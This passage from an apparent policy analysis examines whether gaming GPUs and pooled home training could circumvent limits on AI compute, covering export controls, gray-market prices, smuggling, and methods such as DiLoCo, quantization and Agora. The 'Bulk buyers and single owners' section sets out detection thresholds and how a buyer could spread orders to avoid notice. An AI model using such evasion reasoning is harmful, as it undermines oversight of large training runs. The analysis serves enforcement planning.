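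In April 2025, the government also restricted memory bandwidth, telling Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, an accelerator made for China, and other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. Tom's Hardware puts the memory limit at 1.4 TB/s, below the RTX 5090's 1.79 TB/s. Nvidia had prepared a reduced version of the 5090 for China, the RTX 5090D, but that card had the same 32 GB of memory and the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia reportedly had to stop selling it too, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*.

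Nvidia then cut the card's specifications again. DLCompare's *Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 launches in China with reduced specs* reports that the new version had 24 GB of memory and a quarter less memory bandwidth. That works out to 1.34 TB/s, just below the limit. The card launched in August 2025 at about $2,295.

Sources disagree about whether the RTX 5090D V2 was useful for AI. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, calls it unsuitable for serious training because Nvidia cut its memory and locked its AI performance in firmware. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that Chinese AI buyers used it as a workaround, and a columnist quoted by Asia Times describes the same practice. The smaller memory doesn't show that the card was unsuitable, because the RTX 4090 also has 24 GB and Chinese companies went to considerable trouble to put it into servers. The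 firmware lock is a better reason for doubt, though a slower card can still be useful to someone who can't get an accelerator.

China stopped imports of the card on May 15, 2026. The Financial Times reported this, citing a customs document and two people with knowledge of the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Beijing gave no public reason, but it had been telling Chinese technology companies to buy domestic AI chips.

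The table shows how the rules apply to sales to China in late 2026.

| Card | Memory | US export rules | Chinese import rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | License or approved notification | No specific ban reported |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | License | No specific ban reported |
| RTX 5090D | 32 GB | License | No specific ban reported |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 24 GB | Built to need no license | Blocked since May 2026 |
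| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | Not controlled | Still on sale |

The US government has meanwhile become more willing to let China buy better chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, an accelerator more capable than the H100. The RTX 5090 is well below the rule's performance and bandwidth limits. But exporters must have the chips tested in the United States and show that the recipient screens its customers, which is much more practical for sales to data centers than to gamers.

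### How the forecast has fared

IAPS thought demand for gaming cards would depend largely on the alternatives. Chinese chips are still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly for lack of HBM. By itself, the shortage of Chinese chips should have made gaming cards more attractive.

Smuggled accelerators have reduced the need for gaming cards. Epoch AI counted allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025, equal in computing power to about 1.4 million RTX 5090s. Allegations can be false or exaggerated, and some smuggling is never reported, but the figure suggests that smuggling has already supplied as much computing power as the larger gaming-card stockpiles IAPS considered. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that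 restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

Gaming cards have also lost much of their price advantage. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered more than three times as much rated performance per dollar as an H100. Tom's Hardware found RTX 5090s on China's gray market from $3,500, which reduces the advantage to 1.9 times. The Next Web reported a price of $5,300 on the Korean gray market in 2026, which reduces it to 1.2 times. Above about $6,600, the H100 offers more rated performance per dollar. Peddie mentions illegal sales at ¥91,999, or roughly $13,000. This comparison uses one price for the H100, although a Chinese buyer may also have to pay more for a smuggled H100.

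Gaming cards have therefore served as a stopgap in China, and no single stockpile of the size IAPS imagined has come to light. This is weak evidence about what would happen under a retirement program, because Chinese developers could also get smuggled accelerators, licensed ones or Huawei chips, and a successful program would remove all of these. The RTX 5090's price relative to the H100's would then no longer matter to a determined developer, who would only need to be able to afford the gaming cards.

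### Bulk buyers and single owners

Officials might not notice a fairly large cluster. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing the 2026 paper *How to Catch a GPU*, estimates that enforcement probably fails for clusters below about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the operator doesn't try to hide them, and that concealment could raise this threshold. Matching 10,000 H100s takes about 47,000 RTX 5090s. At 10 percent utilization, these cards would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

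The cards alone would draw up to 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, so inspectors looking for heavy electricity use would be more likely to find the gaming cluster. They could also look for the purchase, which would cost about $94 million at the launch price or $250 million at the Korean price. But 47,000 cards are only a thousandth of the desktop cards manufacturers ship in a year, so a careful buyer could spread the orders among many dealers.

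A retirement program therefore can't ignore gaming cards altogether. It would need rules for bulk sales and for large collections of chips of any kind, and those rules would have to cover used cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China* suggests that most of the older RTX 30-series cards converted for AI came from cryptocurrency miners, who already owned large numbers of them. The program should also check workshops that rebuild cards for servers.

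The measures IAPS recommended also focus on large buyers and would hardly affect someone with one card in a gaming PC. IAPS urged the US government to deny license exceptions to companies on its restricted lists and to require manufacturers to check their customers. It also suggested that manufacturers void warranties and withhold software updates for gaming cards used in data centers.

Collecting that person's card would do little to stop a bulk buyer who can order new ones. The case for collecting is stronger if sales of new cards stop, because a buyer would then have to get used cards from their owners, and a government could requisition them. But a cluster of 47,000 cards would need less than 1 percent of the roughly 6 million RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s estimated to be in use. To prevent one, officials would have to collect more than 99 percent of these cards, including those in the country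 whose government wants them.

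## How training is spread across home computers

Household internet connections are too slow for ordinary training methods. Researchers have found ways to send far less data, though this makes the model somewhat worse. They have also found ways to divide a model among computers that each have too little memory to hold all of it.

### Why ordinary training fails at home

Developers usually spread training over many machines with data parallelism. Each node, meaning one computer or one group of closely connected computers, holds a complete copy of the model. At every step, each node calculates a gradient from its own share of a batch of text. The nodes then average their gradients and make the same change to their copies. This keeps the copies identical, but every node has to send and receive one number per parameter each time.

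Epoch AI calculated how long the transfers would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a typical upload speed for a household:

time = (tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × 2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ connection speed

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a node has to send its gradient and receive the average. At 32 bits per number, that involves 43 trillion bits and takes 8.3 days. All the updates together take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. This excludes computation time, and adding nodes wouldn't help because each would still have to send a full gradient. To finish each exchange within ten minutes, the nodes could train a model of at most 600 million parameters.

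### Fewer exchanges

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each node starts from the same model and trains alone for a number of "inner" steps on its own share of the data. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The nodes average these differences and use the average to update the shared model:

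Δ = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all M nodes of (starting parameters − node's new parameters)

This "outer" update treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses momentum, so it carries part of the earlier outer updates forward. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the nodes' parameters. Every node then receives the updated model and starts the next round of inner steps.

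With 100 inner steps, the nodes exchange data a hundredth as often. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because each trains on different text, and the average of the copies differs slightly from the model they would have produced by exchanging data at every step. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo could use up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. For the 671-billion-parameter model, 500 inner steps would cut the transfer time from 5,300 years to less than 11.

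### The cost of adding nodes

The most systematic measurements of the lost quality come from Google. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training on models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used one, two, four and eight nodes, with 30 inner steps, and generally trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For each combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size, so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

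The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of data-parallel training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Model size | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
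| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

On a single node, DiLoCo saves no communication but still did slightly better than data-parallel training, apparently because the outer momentum helps by itself. Adding nodes generally made the results worse, though less so for larger models, and at 10 billion parameters two nodes did as well as one.

Even a 1 percent difference in loss takes a lot of computation to make up, because loss falls slowly as models grow. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a similar figure. It makes loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of nodes, so going from one node to eight raises the loss by 2.4 percent. Offsetting that increase takes 28 percent more parameters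 and, at 20 tokens per parameter, 28 percent more text, or about 1.6 times as much computation. The losses measured at 2.4 billion parameters imply a smaller factor, around 1.3. These experiments stopped at eight nodes, so any figure for thousands of homes is an extrapolation.

Part of the difficulty is that a training run can use only a limited amount of text per step. In the fitted formula, the best total batch size doubles when the number of nodes rises from one to eight. Each node then processes only a quarter as much text per step as a single node would, so its gradient is less reliable.

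Charles and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps from 1 to 300. A single inner step gave the worst results. With more than one, loss rose as exchanges became rarer, but it rose less for larger models. In a simulation of network traffic, nodes training a 10-billion-parameter model with data-parallel training needed a connection of 105 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing. DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 0.5 gigabits per second, which is still about eight times a household's typical upload speed. However, the simulation assumed that each step took only 0.8 seconds, which would require a large cluster. A slower node takes longer to finish its inner steps, so it can use a slower connection.

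### Smaller exchanges

Nodes can also send fewer bits in each exchange through quantization, which rounds each number so that it takes up less space. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes pooled runs, used 8 bits per number instead of 32 for its INTELLECT-1 model, and Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the method, uses 4. Some researchers have tried a single bit, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown this to work at scale.

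Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection. On its own, this would discard many small changes that matter when they add up. Nodes therefore often use error feedback, in which they store whatever they leave out and add it to the next update:

stored error = (old error + new update) − what the node actually sent

Suppose a node sends only changes of at least 0.5, and one parameter's update is 0.1 in every round. Without error feedback, the node would never send those updates. Error feedback stores them and adds them up, so the total reaches 0.5 in the fifth round and the node sends all of it.

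These methods can be combined. The table applies them one after another to Epoch AI's example of a 671-billion-parameter model and a 60 Mbit/s connection.

| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 32-bit numbers | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| DiLoCo, 500 inner steps | 470 | 8.3 days | 10.7 years |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 470 | 1 day | 1.3 years |
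| The same, sending a quarter of the numbers | 470 | 6.2 hours | 4 months |

The last row is optimistic because it excludes the data needed to identify which numbers a node has sent and assumes that the average comes back equally compressed. Each method also reduces quality somewhat, and Epoch AI cautions that researchers have not tested many of the combinations at scale. But the estimate falls from thousands of years to months, so the methods could perform much worse than this and still save a great deal of time.

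Streaming DiLoCo also lets nodes keep training during an exchange. It divides the model's parameters into groups and exchanges one group at a time, which spreads out the traffic. A node continues with its inner steps while it waits for the average and includes the result a few steps later. If the transfer takes less time than those steps, it doesn't delay training. Together with 4-bit numbers, this reduces the bandwidth a node needs to about a hundredth of what data parallelism requires.

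The home connection is then manageable for a model that fits on one card. For example, eight RTX 4090s could train a model with a billion parameters on batches of half a million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 40 percent utilization each card would need a little under six seconds for its share of a batch, or nine and a half minutes for 100 inner steps. Uploading the changes at 60 Mbit/s would take nine minutes with 32-bit numbers and just over one minute with 4-bit numbers.

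### A model too large for the card

DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model, which is reasonable to expect of a data center but not of a gaming PC. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that people without access to large clusters have to split the model across their computers.

Training with the common method described earlier takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, most of it for the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates. An 8 GB card can train a model of at most 500 million parameters, a 12 GB card 750 million, and a 32 GB RTX 5090 2 billion. These limits leave no room for intermediate results. The 671-billion-parameter model would need about 10,700 GB, so one copy would fill 336 RTX 5090s or 895 cards with 12 GB each. An organizer training it with DiLoCo on eight nodes would need eight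 such groups of cards.

Some of this data can go into the computer's main memory. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pooled runs that keeps the optimizer's data there and updates the parameters on the main processor. About 4 of the 16 bytes per parameter then remain on the card. A 12 GB card can therefore hold up to 3 billion parameters, again not counting intermediate results, but the computer needs another 36 GB of main memory, more than many gaming PCs have. Pluralis Research, the company that developed Agora, required 80 GB of main memory and a card with at least 24 GB.

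The usual way to divide a model among homes is by layers, as with racked gaming cards that lack NVLink. Each home holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends its results, called activations, to the next. After the last stage, gradients travel back through the same stages. Splitting the matrices inside each layer would require far too much communication for a home connection. Researchers have also tried giving different nodes different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters.

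SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, adapts division by layers to unreliable machines. Agora works in a similar way. Several homes hold copies of the same stage, and coordinating programs send each piece of text to one of the available homes at every stage. Faster machines get more work, and the programs skip any that stop responding. The homes that share a stage occasionally average their parameters to keep their copies similar. In a divided model, each home therefore only has to stay in step with the others that hold its stage, and there are far fewer of these than there are cards in the run.

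### Compressing what passes between homes

Dividing a model among computers solves the memory problem, but the computers must then send activations to one another. Agora's first large model represents each token as 5,120 numbers and processes sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the activations for one sequence amount to 671 megabits at 32 bits per number. Sending them from one stage to the next takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, or 11 seconds at 60 Mbit/s. The calculations in a typical stage took less than 0.3 seconds, so the cards would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

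Activations are harder to compress than gradients. Gradients contain a lot of redundant information but activations don't, and errors in activations accumulate from layer to layer (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, *Subspace Networks*, 2025). Error feedback doesn't help much, because the next stage needs the activations for the current piece of text immediately.

Ramasinghe and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, avoid the problem by changing the model. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that started as a representation of the token and its position. They restrict what every layer can add. Its output must be a combination of the same small set of patterns, about 51 of them in Agora's case instead of 5,120 independent numbers. A sender subtracts the starting values, which the receiver already knows or can work out,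 and sends only the amount of each pattern. The receiver can then reconstruct the activations exactly. In symbols, if the columns of a matrix U hold the patterns, the sender transmits

(activations − known starting values) × U

and the receiver multiplies by the transpose of U and adds the starting values back. The gradients on the return trip can be compressed in the same way. This reduces the traffic by a factor of up to 100, so the 671 megabits shrink to 6.7 and take about 0.11 seconds at 60 Mbit/s.

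The compression loses nothing in transit, but the restriction could make the model itself less capable. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that restricted models with billions of parameters trained as well over 80 Mbit/s connections as ordinary models did over 100 Gbit/s connections. They argue that the relevant matrices tend toward this kind of simple structure during training even without the restriction. The restriction leaves Agora's model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same dimensions. Pluralis has a commercial interest in these results, and nobody has yet shown that the restriction remains harmless in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

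### Larger models on the same cards

Supporters of pooled training argue that communication becomes easier as models grow. This argument is called the square-cube law, after the way a cube's volume grows faster than its surface. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. If the width doubles, each home must send twice as many numbers, but the layers it runs have four times as many parameters and take four times as long to calculate. The home therefore has twice as much time to send each number. Avraham and colleagues extend the argument to stages with more layers and to delays, which also matter less when each calculation takes longer.

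These wider layers need four times as much memory, so the square-cube law helps home training only until the gaming cards' memory is full. A card that holds P parameters performs about 2P operations per token on the forward pass, and a full card can't hold more parameters. If the layers keep getting wider after that, the card sends more numbers for the same amount of calculation.

Each layer has about 310 million parameters at Agora's width of 5,120, before compression. At a width of 16,384, which Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, one layer has about 3.2 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, that layer takes up 51 GB, which is too much for any gaming card unless the optimizer's data is kept in main memory. A 24 GB card can then hold one such layer. That card does about two and a half times as much calculation per token as a card holding four of Agora's layers, and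 sends 3.2 times as many numbers. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that limited memory forces organizers to add stages, and that each additional stage adds another delay.

### Delays and dropouts

A piece of text has to pass through every stage twice, once in each direction. In Agora, it also returns to the coordinating program after each stage, so seven stages mean 14 round trips over the internet. The coordinating programs keep the graphics cards busy by sending out many pieces of text at once. Avraham and colleagues needed 745 of these programs to keep about 100 cards busy in one run.

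They measured the effect in the stages that outside contributors could join. The median wait for data was 139 milliseconds, about half the time the calculations took. Fast cards on slow connections spent more than one and a half times as long waiting as calculating. Machines with the longest network delays completed about 40 percent less work than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth beyond the required minimum made no difference. Utilization in these stages was about 20 percent, compared with 36 to 39 percent in the first and last stages, which ran on Pluralis's own machines in a data center. Part of that gap was deliberate, since Pluralis kept spare capacity in the contributors' stages to cover dropouts.

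Pluralis's minimum requirements were also high for a household: a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. It estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive up to 186 Mbit/s at busy moments, about 40 for activations and gradients and the rest for averaging parameters. A typical home upload connection could carry the activations, but averaging would take longer, and more averaging rounds were incomplete in tests at 50 and 100 Mbit/s. The median contributor to the run had a 703 Mbit/s download connection and 504 GB of main memory, which suggests a server rather than a gaming PC. These measurements therefore probably overstate what ordinary homes could do.

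Home computers also join and leave during a run. In Agora, the coordinating program stores the activations for each stage, so when a machine disappears the run loses only the work that machine was doing. A replacement computer from a contributor first downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is already out of date. It then spends 400 steps receiving averaged parameters without training, and another 100 processing text while its own parameters still don't count toward the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this takes almost seven hours, so someone who lent a card for eight hours each night would contribute fully for about one of them. Pluralis's own machines could avoid the wait because they downloaded current parameters quickly from one another.

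A run can tolerate some failed exchanges. In tests with a smaller model of about a billion parameters, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed the averaging rounds, but recovered after the failing machines left. Agora therefore makes a machine leave if it fails two rounds out of three. The copies of a stage also drift apart between rounds, so the return trip must use the same machines as the outward one. When Avraham and colleagues let other copies handle the return trip, the smaller model's loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, a much larger penalty than any in Charles and colleagues' experiments. Drift also limits how many homes can share a stage. Pluralis chose not to add machines to its slowest stage because it expected the slower learning to outweigh the extra speed.

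Google DeepMind and Google Research have also addressed dropouts in DiLoCo. In the original method, all nodes wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which a central program collects updates from whichever nodes are ready. The program waits only for a minimum number of nodes, plus a short grace period if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text. Nodes that fall behind keep training and receive the missed updates later.

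The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails every 13 seconds. When all the chips formed a single node, they did useful work 40 percent of the time, even if the system could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With 16 independent nodes, this rose to 86 percent. Home computers drop out much more often than data center chips. If each one leaves once a day, 6,600 of them cause as many interruptions as the 2.4 million simulated chips. The nodes in the simulation were large clusters, each with a full copy of the model. Homes would have to form groups to hold a copy, and at that rate a group with hundreds of members would lose a member every few minutes.

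### Dishonest participants

A company can trust the machines in its own data center, but an open training run accepts computers from strangers. A participant could send false activations, which would spoil the calculations in every later stage, or false parameters, which would enter the average. Averaging reduces the effect of a false number, but a large enough one can still damage the model.

Agora relies mainly on controlling who joins. A central admission service checks each computer's hardware, connection and identity, and verifies that it is running an unmodified version of the software. A determined attacker might still be able to fake the software check, since he controls his own computer. Computers that pass receive a digital credential that the other machines can check for themselves. Credentials expire, so the organizer can exclude a participant by not renewing one. Pluralis also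 kept the most sensitive work on its own machines, which ran the first and last stages and calculated all the averages. Epoch AI expects that problems of trust and unreliable machines won't prevent large pooled runs, although solving them takes considerable engineering.

These protections make the run more dependent on its organizer. The admission service is a single point that a government could shut down if it could reach the operators.

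### Work that suits home cards best

Home cards are better at running a finished model than at training one. Running a model requires no gradients or optimizer data, so memory use falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 2, or to half a byte if 4-bit numbers are accurate enough. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 512 GB for training but can run in 16 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an RTX 4090. Each card can process different queries without communicating with the others.

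Gaming cards also compare better with accelerators at this work. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The RTX 5090 has only about a fifth of the H100's 16-bit matrix rate but more than half its memory bandwidth. The H100 regains part of its lead because its larger memory lets it answer many more questions at once.

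Developers now improve finished models through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Home GPUs can generate the answers while a central cluster calculates the updates. A 10,000-token answer is a text file of about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a fraction of a second. The organizer scores the answers, so participants can't just claim that theirs are correct.

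The main traffic is the updated model, which every home computer has to download. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes about 11 minutes to download at 200 Mbit/s. The computers can keep working during the download because the method still works with answers from a version of the model that is two to five updates old. If a computer drops out, only its unfinished answer is lost, and it needs only the latest model to rejoin.

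Writing the answers can also make up most of the computation. Prime Intellect used this approach to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 nodes contributing. The nodes writing answers used four times as much computing power as those calculating updates. The organizer discarded groups of answers that were all equally good or bad, because the model could learn nothing from them. Discarding them increased the share of work that the distributed nodes could do.

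Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from, but developers have already published many. Retiring accelerators would not remove those copies. Reinforcement learning also needs a central cluster. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the 512 GB that training holds in memory would fit on seven H100s, well below the 16-H100 threshold in MIRI's draft, or on 16 RTX 5090s.

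## What pooled training has produced so far

Several companies have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters. The largest runs used data center accelerators, so they are weak evidence of what gaming cards in homes can do. The runs that included gaming cards were much smaller.

The table lists the main runs. Pluralis measured the compute for Pluralis-8B. The other compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

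| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 providers, up to 14 nodes at once | Servers with eight H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | Nodes that could each hold the whole model |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion, already trained | – | – | More than 800 nodes | Central cluster plus mixed GPUs |
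| Pluralis volunteer run (2025) | 7.5 billion | – | – | More than 1,700 GPUs | Consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 at once | At least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 nodes, about 60 at once | Gaming, professional and data center cards |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 GPUs | A100s in data centers |

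### Runs on data center accelerators

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first pooled run of this size. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 30 companies and individuals provided H100 servers in five countries. At most 112 H100s worked at once, over connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The servers spent 83 percent of the time computing when spread across several continents, and 96 percent when all were in the United States.

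The resulting model, INTELLECT-1, performed about as well as one would expect from the computing power used to train it, or somewhat worse. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute at around the same time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Meta's Llama 2 7B, which took about 40 percent more compute. The two models scored almost equally on a set of difficult science questions. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent and Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent.

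Consilience, from the company Nous Research, used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did worse on most of the same tests. Lidin and colleagues found that the model from Consilience's first run scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing. The two projects also used different training text and methods, so the low score can't be attributed to pooling alone. Each node had to hold the whole model, which is far too large for a single gaming card.

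Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is the largest completed pooled run by compute. Anyone could join, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain network called Bittensor, but the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, and eight B200s have about the same rated speed as 86 RTX 5090s. The organizers used updates from at most 20 participants per round, and 16.9 on average.

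Insufficient memory, rather than slow connections, kept gaming PCs out of this run. Each participant would have needed about 36 RTX 5090s to hold the model during training. With download speeds limited to 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds to 110 Mbit/s, which some households have, Lidin and colleagues found that participants still spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates.

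Covenant-72B did about as well as older models of similar size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which took almost twice as much compute, and 65.5 for LLM360's K2, which took 15 percent more. Both older models did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models were trained on different text with different methods. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better text, so matching it doesn't show that pooled training works as well as conventional training. Covenant AI ended training with a short phase on higher-quality text that included instructions and math, which improved results on the more complex tests.

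Two companies claim models larger than Covenant-72B, but parameter counts alone are misleading. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that his company, Macrocosmos, trained on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, in five US data centers. Macrocosmos stopped after two days because of the cost, having used about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. At 9,000 tokens per second, processing 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years. The company 0G advertises a 107-billion-parameter model, but in its own comparison it calls its project a general training framework and Covenant-72B a training run.

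BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a trillion-parameter run on the network that trained Covenant-72B, but nobody appears to have completed one. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with no loss in test performance. This was not a pooled run, because Google owns all the data centers.

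### Runs with gaming cards

Volunteers had trained a model on consumer hardware before these projects. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions that their run took 22 days and would have taken more than three months on eight V100s, accelerators that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Even at full rated speed, eight V100s perform only about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months.

Pluralis's volunteer run in 2025, called Node0, involved far more machines. Pluralis reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world helped train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. This is the closest precedent for pooling cards in homes. But the cards weren't necessarily in homes, since people can also rent gaming cards in data centers. It's also unclear from the total how many GPUs were working at once or how much of the training each one did.

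The records for Pluralis-8B are much more detailed. Avraham and colleagues trained it with Agora between May 14 and June 23, 2026. They excluded most data center GPUs to test the system with small cards and ordinary internet connections. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55 percent of the 330 contributed nodes. Another 23 percent were professional cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, and 22 percent were L40S cards, which Nvidia sells for data centers.

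Few of the gaming cards ran at the same time. About 60 contributors were connected at once, and 49 percent of them in late May and 40 percent in late June used one of the two gaming models, which is only 24 to 29 cards. Some of those cards may have been in rented servers, since the contributors' machines had a lot of main memory. By the end, the L40S was the most common card.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Together, the machines had the rated speed of 40 H100s. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model alone, and it ran four machines in each of the five stages between them. If those 20 machines were like Pluralis's others, contributors supplied about 44 percent of the rated speed, or about 18 H100s' worth. Over its 40 days, the run did as much work as about 22 H100s would at 40 percent utilization.

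Pluralis's cap of 60 places limited the number of contributors. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and 208 got in. Pluralis turned most of the others away because the run was full. This is evidence of interest beyond the 60 places, but 612 addresses are very few compared with 200 million gaming cards.

The model learned almost as well as it would have on a conventional cluster. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model with the same design on the same text in one data center for 27,000 steps, and the reference model's loss was slightly lower. Both models had the same restrictions on their layers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those restrictions impaired learning. Pluralis stopped after 60,000 of the 154,900 steps in its planned learning-rate schedule, so the model never reached the final phase, in which smaller adjustments usually improve the results.

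The system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of rated speed as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model. That is a respectable result for machines connected over the internet, though the figure includes Pluralis's own well-connected machines.

INTELLECT-2, the reinforcement learning run described earlier, could in principle have used gaming cards for most of its work. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) write in *INTELLECT-2* that the nodes generating answers "can run on consumer-grade GPUs". But those nodes loaded the 32-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, which takes 64 GB, so a participant would have needed at least three RTX 4090s. The model would have fit on one card if it had been shrunk to 4-bit numbers. The organizers checked every contribution for that kind of change, but a future organizer could allow it.

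Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, the conventionally trained model they started from.

### The distance to the largest models

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, completed afterward, falls within Epoch AI's range for the earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so it hardly changes the comparison. Epoch AI does not appear to have published compute estimates for the closed models released in 2026. If the largest training runs of any kind have continued to grow fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they now use about seven times as much compute as it did.

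The networks may be even further behind than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than the largest data centers. Lidin and colleagues' training settings imply a much lower speed. In each round, each of 20 participants processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step for 30 steps, for a total of 236 million tokens in about 21 minutes. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that works out to 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 3,700 times less than the largest data centers. At the speed Epoch AI estimated, the whole run would have taken only six days.

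For a retirement program, these ratios matter less than the absolute size of a run. Covenant-72B reached almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, but it was trained on accelerators that the program would have collected. Pluralis-8B reached about 3 percent of the limit, and gaming cards supplied only part of that compute.

### Whether pooled runs are catching up

Epoch AI found that the compute used in pooled runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts the trends will last that long and does not expect pooled runs to catch up this decade.

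The annual rate depends on when the growth began. A 600,000-fold increase is 20-fold a year over about four and a half years, but 14-fold a year over five. At 14-fold a year, catching up would take about seven years.

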